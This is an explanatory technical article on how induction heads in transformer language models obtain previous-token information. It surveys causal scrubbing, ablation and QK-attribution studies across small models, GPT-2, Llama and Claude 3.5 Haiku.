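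They checked this by splitting the data. On tokens where induction tends to help, the average change in loss was 0.219 under the three-token hypothesis and 0.907 with the induction heads fully patched, so the hypothesis explained about 76% of the change. On uncommon words that had already appeared in the text, the changes were 0.777 and 1.444, so it explained about 46%. The hypothesis worked much better for induction than for repetition in general. Some of the gap between the textbook circuit and the real keys therefore reflects a second function of head 1.5, and adding sources of previous-token information would not close that part of the gap.

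Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use a vote to illustrate the problem of duplicates. If many identical voters decide an outcome by majority, any majority of them is enough to predict the result, and the rest look irrelevant even though they vote the same way. Path patching and causal scrubbing can both identify such a sufficient group, but neither method establishes that the group is complete.

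### What the scores are worth

One of the Redwood Research researchers behind the study later wrote, in a comment on the original post, that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. A score of 50% might belong to an explanation that is mostly right but leaves out many small factors, or to one that is basically wrong. The researcher suggested judging explanations by their practical use, such as whether they help people construct inputs that make the model fail. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after the study, and the same researcher said the study's negative results had prompted that decision.

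The changes between rows are more informative about the keys than the scores themselves, because each row adds a specific kind of information while the model and data stay the same. But they all describe two heads in one very small model with no MLP layers, so the study couldn't test whether MLP layers contribute to the keys.

### The dispute over how clean these heads are

Christopher Olah, who co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, responded to the Redwood findings in an online discussion. He wrote that he and his colleagues had always thought induction heads could match longer patterns such as [a][b][c], and that the refinements were no surprise. He also argued that induction is at least the main function of most induction heads, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case of a head with one function, especially in larger models.

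The record supports him on longer patterns, since Elhage and colleagues had presented the textbook circuit only as the simplest version. Before publishing its results, Redwood Research asked some of the researchers behind *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to guess how much of the loss the textbook circuit would restore. Their guesses were roughly right, so they can't have believed the simple circuit was complete. Saanum (2025) later found induction heads that also use the tokens before the matching one.

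But longer matching explains only part of the gap. The previous change, which mostly concerned how the model represents single tokens, had raised the combined score from 35% to 62%, and using the last three tokens then raised it to 76%. The original paper had also made a stronger claim about its main example, describing the induction heads there as "totally reliant" on a previous-token head, and its uncorrected diagram showed only one first-layer head feeding them.

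Some of the disagreement comes from using "induction head" for both a behavior and a mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes heads that behave like induction heads from the specific mechanism in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head. The scrubbing results are evidence that this simple mechanism doesn't fully explain heads 1.5 and 1.6, but they don't show that the two heads aren't induction heads.

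The evidence on whether each head has a single function is thinner. Olah said he based his view mainly on informally looking at how heads behave on many random examples. He allowed that induction heads might also do a little of something else, and general copying didn't surprise him because the original paper had introduced induction heads as a kind of copying head. Head 1.5's parroting fits that description. Anthropic's interpretability team later tried to replace an attention layer with one whose heads each had a cleaner function. According to a 2025 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, some of the new heads appeared to perform induction, but the results were "always somewhat messy".

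Olah also objected that the scrubbing results were mostly irrelevant, and the Redwood researcher he was answering came to agree that he was probably right. The argument had been about whether a head does one job or several, while the scrubbing results concern how completely a simple circuit explains the head's behavior.

A head can look like a clean previous-token head on inspection without supplying the whole previous-token signal. A larger model might contain three heads that all attend to the previous position and do nothing else, and an induction head could take its keys from any one of them or from all three.

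## Several heads that each carry part of the signal

The outputs of all earlier heads add up in the residual stream, so several heads can supply the previous-token signal together. Researchers call such a signal distributed, a term that covers several different arrangements. The heads may be redundant, all copying the same information about the preceding token, or complementary, each copying a different part of it. They may also copy from different distances, with one head copying from the preceding token and another from the token before that. A model can combine these arrangements. The usual test, removing one head and checking what stops working, gives a different result for each.

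### What removing one head would show

Removing one of several redundant heads may change almost nothing, because the others still supply a strong match. To find redundant heads, researchers have to remove all but one. If each head alone is enough for induction, and removing the whole group ruins it, the heads can substitute for each other.

When heads are complementary, the damage from removing one depends on which tokens are in the text. Suppose a match on A scores 5, with one head contributing 3 and another 2, and a token A′ differs from A only in the part that the second head copies. A position after A then scores 5 and a position after A′ scores 3, so the position after A gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention. Without the second head, both positions score 3 and the induction head attends to them equally. It still works on most other tokens, though less sharply. A test on random tokens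 seldom contains a pair like A and A′, so it could easily miss this failure.

For heads that copy from different distances, take the text

X A B … Y A C … X A

B and C have each followed A once, so the last token, A, doesn't show which comes next. The token before it, X, points to B, because X also came before the A that B followed. If researchers remove the head that copies from two positions back, the induction head can no longer use X, but it can still complete a plain A B … A with B. The standard test repeats a block of random tokens in which hardly any token occurs twice, so removing that head would reduce performance on the test only a little.

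### A head with 60% of its attention in the right place

In the text A B C A, a perfect previous-token signal gives B a score of 5 and 98% of the induction head's attention. A partial head that puts only 0.6 of its attention on the previous token writes A into B's residual stream at 0.6 of full strength, so B scores 3. B still gets e^3/(e^3+3) ≈ 20.1/23.1, or 87%, of the induction head's attention, as long as the partial head's other 0.4 goes somewhere harmless, such as a marker at the start of the text.

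Now suppose the other 0.4 goes two tokens back. A is two tokens before C, and the head applies the same OV matrix to everything it attends to, so it writes A into C's residual stream in the same form as into B's. C therefore gets a false match with a score of 2. B's share drops to 68%, and C takes 25%. A leak to the current token is worse, because both copies of A then score 2 and B's share drops to 56%.

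Further heads add to the true match, and sometimes to the false ones. In this table, every head puts 0.6 of its attention on the previous token:

| Earlier heads | Score at B | Score at C | Score at last A | Attention on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, with a harmless leak | 3 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
| One, leaking two back | 3 | 2 | 0 | 68% |
| Two, both leaking two back | 6 | 4 | 0 | 88% |
| Three, all leaking two back | 9 | 6 | 0 | 95% |
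| Two, one leaking two back and one three back | 6 | 2 | 2 | 96% |
| Two, with harmless leaks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 99% |

Leaks add up when they come from the same distance and the heads write them in the same form. Each extra head then adds 3 at B and 2 at C, so B's lead grows by only 1 per head. One head with larger weights would do just as well: doubling the score of a full match to 10 also gives 6 at B and 4 at C. Two heads that leak from different distances do better, because their true matches fall on the same position and their false ones don't. (An MLP layer between these heads and the induction head might also remove part of a leak.)

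How redundant the heads look depends on the length of the text. Suppose three redundant heads each add 3 to the match's attention score and have harmless leaks. In A B C A, removing one of them lowers the attention to B from 99.96% to 99.3%, and a single head still gives 87%. With one match among 1,000 positions, three heads give B 89%, two give 29% and one gives 2%. Someone who tested this model only on short texts would conclude that no single head matters much, even though all three would look essential on long texts.

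### Three previous-token heads in a small model

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied a model in which removing heads one at a time was misleading. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLP layers and 64-dimensional vectors. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give that character's label. For example, the answer to A 0 B 1 A is 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model couldn't memorise them. It reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the sequence.

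The attention patterns showed three previous-token heads in the first layer, numbered 1, 2 and 5. When Singh and colleagues removed them one at a time, only head 2 seemed to matter much. They then kept a single head in each layer and tested every pair. Head 2 brought three second-layer heads above 50%, head 5 brought two and head 1 brought one. The best pair, which included head 2, reached 90%.

They also separated two effects of removing a first-layer head. The removal can change where the second layer attends, or it can change the values that layer copies. They isolated the first effect by keeping the second layer's values as they were before the removal, and the second effect by keeping its attention patterns fixed in the same way.

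| Removed first-layer heads | Accuracy with values held | Accuracy with attention held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 69.87% | 99.85% |
| The other five | 99.32% | 34.27% |

So the previous-token heads mostly determined where the second layer attended, and the other five mostly affected what it copied. But 69.87% is well above 50%, and removing all eight heads with values held lowered accuracy to 11%, so the other five must also have supported some of the matching. Removing those five while keeping the previous-token heads had hidden this contribution, just as removing one previous-token head had hidden its neighbours' contributions.

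The three heads that Singh and colleagues call redundant could partly replace each other, but this doesn't show that they copied the same information. Each sequence contained only two characters, so a head needed to copy just enough to tell those two apart. Three heads that each copied a different third of the information might have passed the same test. Sequences with many similar characters would have been a harder test.

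It is also unclear why training produces heads that the finished model can do without. Singh and colleagues found that a network with only one working second-layer head still learned the task, but somewhat later. Extra induction heads may therefore form because they speed up learning, and the same could be true of extra previous-token heads.

They also tried to read the connections directly from the weights, using a score for how strongly one head's output matrix lines up with a later head's key matrix. The score picked out head 2 but was otherwise much noisier than the tests with single pairs of heads. This may be partly because the score counts every direction equally, including ones the model hardly uses.

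### One attention pattern across a whole layer

The head may not be the right unit of analysis. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) found a single mechanism that produces previous-token attention in most heads of a layer. Their model had four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters, and they trained it on ordinary text.

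The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The pieces are trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any given token. The others must be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination, even one that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. A layer's query matrix holds the queries of all its heads side by side, so one piece can extend across several heads.

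In the second layer, the strongest previous-token head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and most of the others put some there too. The largest piece of the layer's query matrix (q:316) and the largest piece of its key matrix (k:329) are necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both are large in the strongest head and substantial in others. Because they are nearly always active, they respond little to which words are present. The score they produce together depends on distance instead, and is high for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. (This dependence on distance comes from the model's rotary position encoding.)

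When Braun and colleagues removed q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other pieces of the query matrix hardly changed average attention. They also subtracted only what q:316 and k:329 together add to the attention scores. This eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid them moderate or strong attention. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore causal, and it doesn't depend on the whole decomposition being accurate. (The decomposition as a whole is only approximate: a long enough adversarial search still finds supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the output drastically.)

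If one query-key pair makes several heads favour nearby tokens, those heads are more likely to all leak attention to the token two back, which is the case where false matches add up. The same query piece, paired with a different key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines, also makes several heads attend to recent boundaries in the text. Some of the attention that the strongest head doesn't give to the previous token goes to these boundaries.

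The heads follow the same rule for where to attend but seem to copy different information. Each head can pass on at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Braun and colleagues found that the directions the heads read from overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less, while the directions they write to overlap about as much as chance predicts, or slightly more. This is consistent with the heads being complementary, in which case they could together copy more about the preceding token than any one of them could alone. However, the differences from chance were small, and Braun and colleagues describe the evidence as weak.

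Some overlap is expected by chance. If two 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space are chosen at random, a vector in one has on average a sixth of its squared length in the other. Heads that read distinct directions may also be able to replace each other for induction, because 128 dimensions could be plenty to tell most tokens apart. Two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.09 in magnitude in 128 dimensions, against 0.04 in 768, though real embeddings aren't random. Measuring the overlap between the heads that feed the induction heads can't show whether the induction heads need every part of the signal.

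Braun and colleagues follow this signal only to the output of the layer, not into an induction head. They trace a few predictions through the whole model, but none involves induction. In "The princess lost her crown", previous-token attention in the last layer carries the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", where it directly raises the score of "her". When they removed the piece that writes this information, the model's top prediction became "his". In the text "< u , v >", attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to "v", partly through q:316 and k:329, where it helps form a third-layer query for an opening bracket. So previous-token attention can affect the output directly or change a later query without contributing to an induction head's keys.

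### Heads that look further back

A token from two positions back is a leak if it looks the same as one from the previous position. If a separate head writes it in a different form, it becomes extra context. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues construct a circuit with one first-layer head per distance, each writing to its own part of the residual stream. With two such heads, the induction head's score for position j is

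β₁ [x_(j-1) = x_i] + β₂ [x_(j-2) = x_(i-1)]

Each bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights for the two comparisons. In the text X A B … Y A C … X A, with β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 2, both tokens before B match, so B scores 7. Only the A before C matches, so C scores 5. B therefore gets 88% of the attention split between B and C. Without the second comparison, each would get half.

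The previous-token head matters more than the longer-range head because removing it breaks both comparisons. It supplies the keys for the first comparison and the query for the second. The longer-range head supplies only the key for the second, so removing it breaks only that comparison.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained models on random sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, where the next token depends on the previous two. These models developed the same arrangement, with one first-layer head copying from one position back and another from two positions back. An ordinary two-layer transformer with an MLP also developed it, so the result doesn't depend on the simplified architecture they used for the construction.

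These models also attended to positions that matched only one of the two tokens. These partial matches can improve predictions when the full pair has occurred too rarely to show what usually follows it. In the A B C A example, by contrast, attention to the wrong position was a mistake. In one task, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations. Models trained on that task learned a larger weight for the more recent token, which makes sense because a match on that token alone was better evidence than a match on the older one alone.

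A model doesn't necessarily need a separate head for each distance. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two heads in the first layer and one in the second can match contexts of any fixed length. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some induction heads in large language models learn which successor fits the wider context over the course of a text.

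In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell measured two first-layer heads of a small two-layer model without MLP layers and found that one covers several distances at once. That head averages over the last four or five tokens. Given only position vectors, it puts 0.59 of its attention two tokens back, 0.28 one back and 0.10 three back. With real tokens, its attention is more spread out. The other head is a fairly clean previous-token head. On random tokens, it divides its attention mainly between the previous token and the marker at the start of the text, with about 0.07 each on the current token and the token two back.

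In a second post, *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, Farrell tested what the model can do with such an average. The text contains two stretches that differ only in their first and last tokens, such as A X B and C X D, and then repeats the start of the first, A X. To give B a higher probability than D, the model has to use the A.

| Length of each stretch | Probability of B | Probability of D |
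| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

The preference for B shrinks as the stretches get longer and disappears at six tokens, roughly where the averaging head stops reaching.

Farrell then changed the final A to C and measured how much of the preference for B came back after restoring the original output of one head at a time. Both the previous-token head and the averaging head mattered for stretches of three tokens, and the averaging head mattered most for stretches of four or five. But this experiment only tests the query, because the change comes after both earlier stretches and leaves the keys at B and D the same. The averaging head's role in the keys is inferred, because the key at B must contain information about an A at least two positions back, and the previous-token head barely attends that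 far.

An average might not preserve the order of its tokens. Farrell tested this with a text in which B had twice followed A, Y and X, in that order. The text ended in Y, A and X, and the model still strongly preferred B. Farrell cautiously concluded that the averaging head isn't very sensitive to order. However, the main alternative to B had followed an X with neither A nor Y just before it, so the test shows only that the model prefers a continuation that followed the same tokens in a different order to one that followed different tokens.

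An average with unequal weights keeps some information about order. With a weight of 0.28 on the token one back and 0.59 on the token two back, swapping two unrelated tokens reduces the match between query and key to about 77% of its full value. An induction head with large enough weights could use that difference.

### Removing previous-token heads from Llama

The evidence so far comes from small models. For a larger one, the main evidence is Arditi's 2026 ICLR blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. It studies Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, and suggests that a few previous-token heads matter a great deal.

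The task places 16 common words on a four-by-four grid. The model reads a 1,400-word random walk, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before, and has to predict a possible next word. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. An induction head can do this well, because any word that followed the current word earlier in the walk must be one of its neighbours.

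Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how much attention they gave to the previous position on repeated random tokens, and separately by how strongly they behaved like induction heads. Arditi then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero and measured accuracy near the end of the walk:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
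| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

(The random heads exclude the top 32 of both kinds.)

Chance on this task is about 0.19, since a word has three neighbours on average. Removing two of the 1,024 heads therefore eliminated more than 40% of the model's advantage over chance. If many heads had contributed equally, or many spare heads had copied the same information, removing two should have had much less effect. So the signal seems fairly concentrated in this model on this task.

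But these two heads don't supply all the previous-token information. Without them, the model still performed far better than chance, and removing 30 more previous-token heads lowered accuracy by roughly as much again. Singh and colleagues' small model was similar, in that one head was much more important than the others but the others also worked. The heads may still be redundant despite the large drop, because heads that copy the same information can each look essential if their total signal is only just strong enough, as in the example with three heads.

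### Why the damage can't be assigned to the keys

Setting a head's output to zero removes its effect on everything later in the model, including queries, values, MLP layers and the final prediction as well as an induction head's keys.

The grid task makes this problem worse because a walk can always turn back, so the previous word is always a valid next step. A previous-token head that raised the score of the word it copied would improve accuracy without any induction head. Removing that head would then lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to the induction heads' keys.

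Removing the top 32 previous-token heads seems to lower accuracy partly by affecting something other than the keys of the top 32 induction heads. If those keys were the only route, removing the induction heads altogether should lower accuracy at least as much. But accuracy was about 0.40 without the induction heads, compared with 0.30 without the previous-token heads. With the induction heads removed, accuracy also kept rising as the walk went on, whereas it levelled off when the previous-token heads were removed. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 might explain both differences, and so might uses of the previous token that don't involve induction.

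A replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried to separate two possible contributions of these heads. Late in a walk, the model's average vectors for the 16 words form a rough map of the grid. Arditi argues that the map is a side effect of previous-token heads mixing each word's vector with those of its neighbours, since even random vectors form such a map after one round of mixing. When the replication removed a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the map, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no such effect, so the map, or something stored in the same directions, is useful to the model.

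Removing both the subspace and the top two previous-token heads did more damage than removing either alone. With the top 32 heads removed, accuracy was 28%, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, barely above chance. The replication concludes that the top two heads help in some way besides building the map, and that other components help build it. That seems right, but it doesn't identify the keys. The subspace could contain part of the previous-token signal from other heads, in which case both removals would weaken the same keys, or it could equally contain information the model uses directly to predict a neighbour.

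Setting outputs to zero can also do damage simply by giving later layers unusual input, as Redwood Research warned. The test with 32 random heads partly controls for this, since zeroing them didn't ruin the task, but zeroing a head with an unusually large output could still disturb later layers more than zeroing a typical one.

To measure the contribution to the keys, researchers would have to replace these heads' outputs only where the induction heads compute their keys, as causal scrubbing did in the two-layer model. They would also have to check the order of the layers, since a previous-token head can't affect an induction head in an earlier layer. And they would have to search more widely for heads that carry previous-token information, because ICLR Blogposts' ranking uses random tokens. A head that attends to the previous word only when the two words form a familiar phrase would get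 a low score, and could end up among the random controls.

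## Heads that select the preceding word by its content

A positional previous-token head attends one position back regardless of the words. Other heads choose where to attend based on the words themselves, such as a head that attends from a name to the title before it. In ordinary text, such a head could put the same information into an induction head's keys. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that seem to work this way in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

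### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

To see what produces an attention score r_i^T W_QK r_j, where r_i and r_j are the residual streams at the query's position and at the candidate position, Kamath and colleagues first break each residual stream into features. A feature is a direction with a recognisable meaning, such as "this token is a first name". For each layer they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the residual stream by adding up a few features from a large stock. If v_m is the direction of feature m and a_m(i) is its strength at position i, then

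r_i ≈ Σ_m a_m(i) v_m

Substituting this for both positions turns the score into

Σ_m Σ_n a_m(i) a_n(j) (v_m^T W_QK v_n)

plus terms for a constant bias and for whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. This is QK attribution. Each term pairs one query feature with one key feature. Suppose "first name" has a strength of 2 at "Sally", "title" has a strength of 1.5 at "Aunt", and the head's weights give this pair a value of 1. The pair then adds 3 to the score. (The four-term expansion of the textbook circuit works the same way, with two parts at each position instead of many features.)

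A second calculation, of how much each head contributes to the link between two features, identifies the heads worth examining. For a feature v_s at one position and a feature v_t in the next layer at another position, a head's contribution is the product of the two features' strengths, the head's attention between the positions, and v_t^T W_OV v_s.

QK attribution explains individual attention scores, but how much attention a position receives also depends on the scores of competing positions. QK attribution also misses any effect of position that doesn't come from the residual stream, such as the effect of rotary position encoding.

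### How "Aunt" reaches "Sally"

The main example is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". For an induction head at the second "Aunt" to find "Sally" by the standard mechanism, the residual stream at "Sally" must contain information about the "Aunt" before it. Kamath and colleagues traced the links between these two tokens. Most connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature labelled "last token was Aunt", and a subset of several heads carries nearly all the strong links.

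The scores of these heads come mainly from pairs of a first-name feature at "Sally" and a feature at "Aunt" that responds to titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The heads apparently attend to "Aunt" because it is a title and "Sally" is a first name.

But "Aunt" is also the adjacent word, and the analysis left out position. Kamath and colleagues note that in a text with several titled names, each name should attend to the nearest title, and they leave that question for later work.

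A simple calculation shows how much position could matter. Suppose each name in a text has a different title and gives all its attention to titles, and a full-strength signal produces a match score of 5. With five names and no preference for the nearest title, the last name splits its attention five ways, so its own title arrives at a fifth of full strength. When that title comes up again, the last name scores 1. The other four names score 0, because they came before the title and can't contain it. The table gives the last name's share of the attention that goes to names:

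| Titled names in the text | No preference for the nearest title | Nearest title scores 2 higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 92% | 99% |
| 5 | 40% | 87% |
| 10 | 15% | 51% |

Content alone would be enough for "Aunt Sally", where there is only one titled name. It would often fail in a novel about a large family, where even a modest preference for nearby words would help a lot.

### Heads that combine position and content

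There is some evidence of such a combination in GPT-2 small. Head 4.11 looks like a clean previous-token head from its outputs, since all the features examined for it in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fit that description. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) looked at the head's weights instead. Like Braun and colleagues, they split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, but they also link each piece to a feature of the residual stream.

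Cao and colleagues used the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At "went", head 4.11 attends to "John". The four largest contributions to this attention score come from pieces that are active on every token except the first, so they probably depend little on the words. Other strong contributions pair a "follows a name" piece in the query with a "names" piece in the key. Cao and colleagues deleted each group from the weights. Deleting the name-related pieces changed the attention from "went" to "John" the most, while attention to previous tokens fell at many positions.

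The query at "went" already contains a component labeled "follows a name" before head 4.11 acts. If the label is right, an earlier layer had already supplied some previous-token information, and head 4.11 used it to fetch more. The same circuit has another previous-token head in layer 2. The component might instead respond to verbs that usually come after names, in which case no earlier head is needed.

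In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one early head attends to the previous token only in certain cases. Earlier work had described it as measuring the width of a line of text. Using *HeadVis*, a tool for viewing heads across a large sample of ordinary text, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that the head also attends from a later piece of a split word to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front. The second case arises because the model's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into 1 and 776. It is unclear whether any induction head uses this head's output.

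The year behaviour also shows how little a few examples can reveal about a head. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed text, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the feature pairs had suggested that it would respond to all years from 1000 to 1999. The same caution applies to the heads in the "Aunt Sally" text, which Kamath and colleagues label by what they do on that text, without expecting the labels to describe them in general. A head that connects "Sally" to "Aunt" might well attend to the previous token in many other phrases, either because of their content or regardless of it.

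### What the induction heads match

At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads copies "Sally" forward. Their scores are higher for names in general, and higher still for the names of aunts and uncles. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an earlier attempt to break attention into feature pairs, reports something similar in GPT-2 small, where a query feature that responds to titles raises attention to names.

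"Sally" is the only name in the text, so the general preference could have been enough. To find out, Kamath and colleagues selected the 3 to 10% of heads that contributed most to the copying and scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' keys. Removing them ended the induction completely, and Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead.

The specific match is therefore necessary on this text. "Sally" alone doesn't show that she is an aunt, so that information must have come from earlier in the text, most obviously from the word "Aunt". But the experiment changed the feature directly and didn't change the heads that carry "Aunt" to "Sally". It is therefore an inference that the "last token was Aunt" signal leads to the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature. An MLP layer may contribute to this step by combining the signal with "Sally".

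Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. This is evidence that the heads that use the signal are redundant, but it doesn't show how many heads supply it.

In another text, "Aunt Mary Sue" appears first and "Aunt Mary" comes at the end, and Haiku predicts "Sue". Two pairs contribute separately to the attention on "Sue":

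- "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key
- "name of an aunt or uncle" in both the query and the key

Cross pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little to the score. There must therefore be at least two separate matches, because if one direction in the query and one in the key produced the whole score, the cross pairs would contribute a lot too.

The first is the textbook match on the previous token. The second requires earlier heads to have added information to both the query and the key, since "Mary" is an aunt's name only because of the "Aunt" before it. It also uses information from further back, because "Aunt" is two tokens before "Sue". On its own, the second match probably wouldn't pick out "Sue" reliably, since the first "Mary" is part of the same aunt's name and should match almost as well. The "token after Mary" match can distinguish "Sue"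 from that "Mary".

In GPT-2 small, it is harder to see what separates the candidates. Head 5.5, the induction head that Cao and colleagues studied, attends from the second "John" to "went". The largest contribution pairs "names" in the query with "follows a name" in the key, and deleting both pieces removed this attention entirely. But "and" also follows a name, Mary, so this pair alone can't explain a preference for "went" over "and". Cao and colleagues split each matrix into 6,144 pieces and found none that specifically represented "token after John", but they suggest that a finer split might reveal one.

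The deletion doesn't show that only the category matters. A large shared term may raise attention to both "went" and "and" above the rest of the text, while a smaller term determines which of the two gets more. Deleting the large term would then ruin the attention even though the choice between the two words depended on the small one. The same could be true of the aunt-name feature in Haiku, which doesn't distinguish aunts from uncles. If the text contained an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Bob, other information would have to determine which name gets more attention.

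### What counts as previous-token information

A key that contains "follows a name" doesn't identify the previous token, but it does depend on it. One way to sort such cases is to keep the token at a position fixed, change what comes before it, and see which changes alter the key. The labels imply the following results, although nobody seems to have run these particular comparisons:

| Information in the key | A change that should remove it | A change that should leave it intact |
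| --- | --- | --- |
| Token after "Mary" | "Mary" to "Jane" | none |
| Token after a name | "John" to "the" | "John" to "James" |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | "Aunt" to "Captain" | "Aunt" to "Uncle" |
| Newline after an "ee" sound | "dream" to "night" | "dream" to "team" |

The last row comes from a head that Luger and colleagues found in Haiku. In a poem with no earlier "gleam" to match, it attended from "gleam" back to the newline after "dream". The main query feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature was a newline after an "ee" sound. The head copied the newline as an ordinary induction head would, so only the matching was unusual. Other heads of this kind match a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those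 in middle layers often matched more loosely.

All four kinds of information can depend on the preceding token, but they don't have to. It seems fair to count a feature as previous-token information if changing only the preceding token would remove it, as with "name of an aunt" in "Aunt Sally". In "my aunt, whose name is Sally", that feature should still be active, but "aunt" is several tokens before "Sally". Whether a feature counts therefore depends on the text as well as the feature.

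Luger and colleagues give an example where the information clearly comes from further away. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from an "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, which gave the "a" Zambian features. A later head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to this unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08. The later head isn't an induction head, but this is still K-composition.

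Random token sequences contain little familiar content, so only the literal identity of the preceding token is useful. Induction heads, by definition, pass the standard test on such sequences. Heads that depend entirely on familiar content therefore can't be their only source of previous-token information, though they may provide much of the signal on ordinary text.

### Induction over whole words

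Some heads copy multi-token words as a unit, and for these heads the previous token is often the wrong thing to match. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Each prompt contained a string of random tokens and a multi-token name, followed by the same string and the name's first token. In a second version, they replaced everything in the first half, which left nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output at the last random token of the intact version into the second version, and measured how much the probability of the name's second token rose.

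A head that raises this probability helps predict a token two steps ahead, so it may be carrying the whole name. Feucht and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,024 names. They separately ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of the next token in random sequences. The two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. No head had much effect on random tokens two steps ahead. The largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

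Heads that copy single tokens attend to the next token to be copied, whereas word-level heads tend to attend to the last token of the word. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's copying score and its attention to the corresponding position was 0.63 for single tokens and 0.44 for words.

This changes what information the keys must contain. Suppose a random token X comes just before a four-token name. A head that attends one position back copies information about X to the name's first token, but a word-level head at the next X has to find the fourth. If the word-level head does this by matching X, information about X must have travelled four positions. It could have been carried by a chain of heads, one head that reaches further back, or a head that gathers the whole name at its last token. Feucht and colleagues didn't trace the route. The heads in their attention test also may not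 have matched X, since they could have attended to the name because it was the only real one among shuffled tokens.

Their test with vocabulary lists is better evidence that these heads select the right word. The prompt listed ten numbered words, and the model had to write a parallel list, such as their English translations. Replacing the word-level heads' outputs with their averages damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms far more than literal copying. In Llama-2-7b, averaging the token-level heads' outputs instead ruined the copying of nonsense tokens but hardly affected the other tasks. Disabling 32 of its token-level heads made the model paraphrase a sentence it was supposed to repeat.

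Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved broadly the same way, although in OLMo disabling the word-level heads also hurt nonsense copying. In Pythia, disabling the token-level heads also hurt translation and the other tasks that depend on meaning. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated because Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion.

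### Choosing among several successors

If a token has appeared several times with different successors, storing its exact identity in the keys isn't enough to distinguish between them. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times and compared induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended most to the latest copy, another to the first, and a third spread its attention over all of them. When they scrambled the words of the third copy, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. The individual words hadn't changed, so the keys or queries must have contained information about the surrounding text.

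*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* investigates where this information comes from. Its main task arranges the same eight tokens in four different orders and repeats each order eight times, shuffling the blocks. A token can have several successors, and the correct one depends on the current block's order. In all seven models tested, which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads learned over the course of the text to attend to successors from blocks with the same order. These heads were in later layers, while heads in earlier layers kept attending to successors from blocks with other orders as well.

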